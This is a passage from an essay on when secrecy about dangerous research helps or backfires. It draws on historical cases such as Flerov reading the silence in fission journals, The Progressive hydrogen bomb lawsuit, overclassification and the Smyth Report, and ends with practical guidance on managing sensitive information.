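Historians disagree about whether the silence affected Germany's programme. The most likely effect concerns graphite. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, apparently because his sample was impure, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's withheld result might have led them to check. The historian Mark Walker has argued that this mistake is given too much weight. Other German scientists understood the problem of impurities, and the army considered the cost of making graphite pure enough. By early 1942 the army had concluded that nuclear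 weapons would not decide the war, and it never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

Given Walker's argument, the secret alone is unlikely to have prevented a German bomb, though it may have delayed the Germans. The secret was a measurement, which someone else would have had to repeat correctly. The related idea that a reactor could produce a new explosive was harder to contain, and German physicists reached it themselves.

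### What Flerov noticed

Anyone who knew what the journals should have contained could notice that papers on fission were missing. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause, and they published a short report in the Physical Review. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that American papers on fission had almost disappeared and that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it.

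Flerov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

How much an observer can learn from silence depends on the other explanations for it. Suppose Flerov initially thought there was a 10% chance of a secret bomb project, and that such a project had a 90% chance of producing this silence. If the silence had only a 2% chance of occurring without a project, he should have become 83% sure that one existed. But many physicists had left their usual research for other war work, such as radar. If that raised the chance of silence without a project to 30%, he should have been only 25% sure.

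Flerov was right, but his letter may not have changed Soviet policy. Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a uranium bomb in the autumn of 1941. The government ordered new work on uranium in September 1942, but historians do not know whether Stalin read the letter. Flerov's reasoning still shows that withholding a whole line of research can alert others, because they may notice that the papers have stopped. A steady supply of harmless papers would have made the gap much harder to see.

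### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a small political magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written the article from public information and interviews with experts. The magazine's editors had sent it to the Department of Energy and asked whether it was accurate.

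The government argued that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing an official document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government also argued that individually harmless facts could be dangerous together.

In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country make a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone make one at home. He saw no reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would restrict free speech, but mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

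Two disclosures then undermined the government's case. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found sensitive reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, wrote a long letter containing similar information and sent copies to newspapers. A paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on September 16. The government abandoned the case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

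Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, thought officials had created the problem themselves. If the Department of Energy had answered the editors with its usual "no comment", he said, the article would have attracted little attention and people would soon have forgotten it. By going to court instead, the government told the world that Morland had got something important right, and gave Hansen a reason to write his letter.

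DeWitt could not test this prediction, and an article with that subject might have found readers anyway. The harm is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that the article or the letter helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, and a country that tried would first need a working fission bomb. The government clearly lost control of the information, and its six months of legal work came to nothing.

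### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows defenders down when it keeps them from information they need. Some of the obvious defenders against botulinum toxin H waited years for the strain. Lewis and colleagues add that inappropriate secrecy can hamper emergency response. They also mention the worry that censorship may drive troubling research underground, where nobody can judge which dangers are real.

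People who do not know about a danger may also create it by accident. The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about workers at the Manhattan Project's uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who did not know what the material was for and stored it in ways that risked starting a chain reaction. The army wanted to keep them ignorant, but gave way when the scientists at Los Alamos insisted that they could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people running it understood the danger.

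Secrecy can also protect insiders from scrutiny. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secret programmes are easy to corrupt because outsiders cannot criticise them. When officials use secrecy to hide bad work or win political fights, the country's technology suffers.

An insider may even be the attacker. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and contained phrases such as "Death to America". CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how they shaped President Bush's view of the terrorist threat by seeming to show that terrorists were using weapons like anthrax inside the United States. But the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked at the same laboratory for 27 years. Ivins had access to anthrax because of his job, not because of secrecy, but he would have escaped suspicion under a policy of trusting insiders and suspecting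 everyone else. Leitenberg counts $57 billion in American spending on biological defence after the attacks, some of which probably increased the number of people with similar access.

Officials also tend to keep too much secret. Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, blames vague rules. An American official may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, which the rules define only as harm. The official must be able to describe the damage but does not have to describe it. In the 2011 financial year, officials made more than 127,000 new decisions to classify information and reused classified information in new records over 92 million times. Protecting classified information that year cost $12.62 billion.

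Officials make so many decisions about what to keep secret that some contradict each other. A 2004 Senate report blacked out the price that Iraqi agents had agreed to pay for an aluminium tube, then printed it nine pages later ($17.50). The CIA published the total intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998 but refused to publish it for 1999. Its director swore that releasing the figure could damage national security, and a court accepted this. The government began publishing the total regularly in 2007, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it. The commission also found that agencies punished people for sharing too much information but seldom rewarded them for sharing it.

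One perverse advantage of overclassification is that a spy learns very little from seeing that a document is marked secret, because officials have marked millions of harmless ones the same way. But the staff can't use the marking to pick out the few dangerous documents either, so they may handle those as carelessly as the rest.

### When secrecy is worth the cost

These harms are large when the secret is a software flaw that thousands of engineers could repair, and small when it is a weapon design that helps nobody build a defence. Judge Warren's remark about technical details reflects the same difference, since citizens can argue about how many hydrogen bombs to build, what they cost and who may order their use without learning how to make one.

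The Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, is the strongest example of openness that helped a rival. The American government published it in August 1945, partly to inform the public and partly to mark what scientists could safely discuss. Szilard complained that it clearly showed other countries the road to follow. Boyd cites the historian Michael Gordin, who considers it perhaps the most important American source of information for the Soviet bomb project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies. Even without a blueprint, Soviet scientists saved time because they learned from the report which approaches had worked.

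The public gained something from the report, since voters could hardly judge a weapon they knew nothing about. But a shorter account could have explained what the bomb did without describing ways to make it.

Some defences also depend on secrecy. Boyd describes a study of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. A visible steering lock sends a thief to the next car, whereas LoJack reduced theft more widely because thieves knew some cars had it but could not tell which. Owners gained from publicity about the device and from secrecy about where it was installed.

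Kantrowitz's objection still applies to the institutions that keep such secrets. It supports letting independent inspectors see how a programme spends its money and handles its materials, which they can do without publishing a design. An institution that refuses inspection may be protecting itself as well as the public.

### Keeping a secret in practice

As with the bird flu papers, researchers should decide what to withhold before the work begins. Szilard's proposal failed partly because the Paris team had results and a reputation to protect. In 2005 an American health official asked a journal to hold a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply, calling it "a road map for terrorists". The request came just before publication and drew attention to the paper, which the journal published after a short delay.

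A group that withholds something should avoid drawing attention to it. Boyd praises three analysts of radiological terrorism for their discretion. They wrote that one kind of attack could readily kill several hundred people, and then added "We will not describe it". They kept the method secret but revealed to every reader that there was a method worth finding, which they could have avoided by leaving out the whole passage.

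For the same reason, a laboratory or agency should give one standard answer to all questions about sensitive work, including harmless ones. Journals could likewise omit certain details from every paper on a subject, so that no single gap stands out. After a religious group in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella in 1984, officials quietly asked a medical journal not to describe the method for twelve years, and the editors agreed. Nobody can tell whether this prevented a copycat attack, but at least no public dispute drew attention to the method.

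Each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, by the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. But the smallest possible group is not always the safest, because it may leave out someone who would have noticed a mistake or built a defence. Workers at Oak Ridge, for example, needed to know how to store uranium safely but not how the bomb was designed.

A restriction also needs a review date, as Navaie proposes, and events such as a rival's paper or an unexplained question from a journalist should prompt an earlier review. The restriction should end if nobody can describe the harm any more.

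The people keeping a secret should assume that it will leak and prepare for the leak. When word of the PHP flaws got out early, website owners needed a patch and clear instructions within hours. A team can write the warning in advance, list the people who must receive it first and test any temporary protection. It should also decide who will speak to the press, since an official improvising under pressure may confirm which part of a rumour is true.
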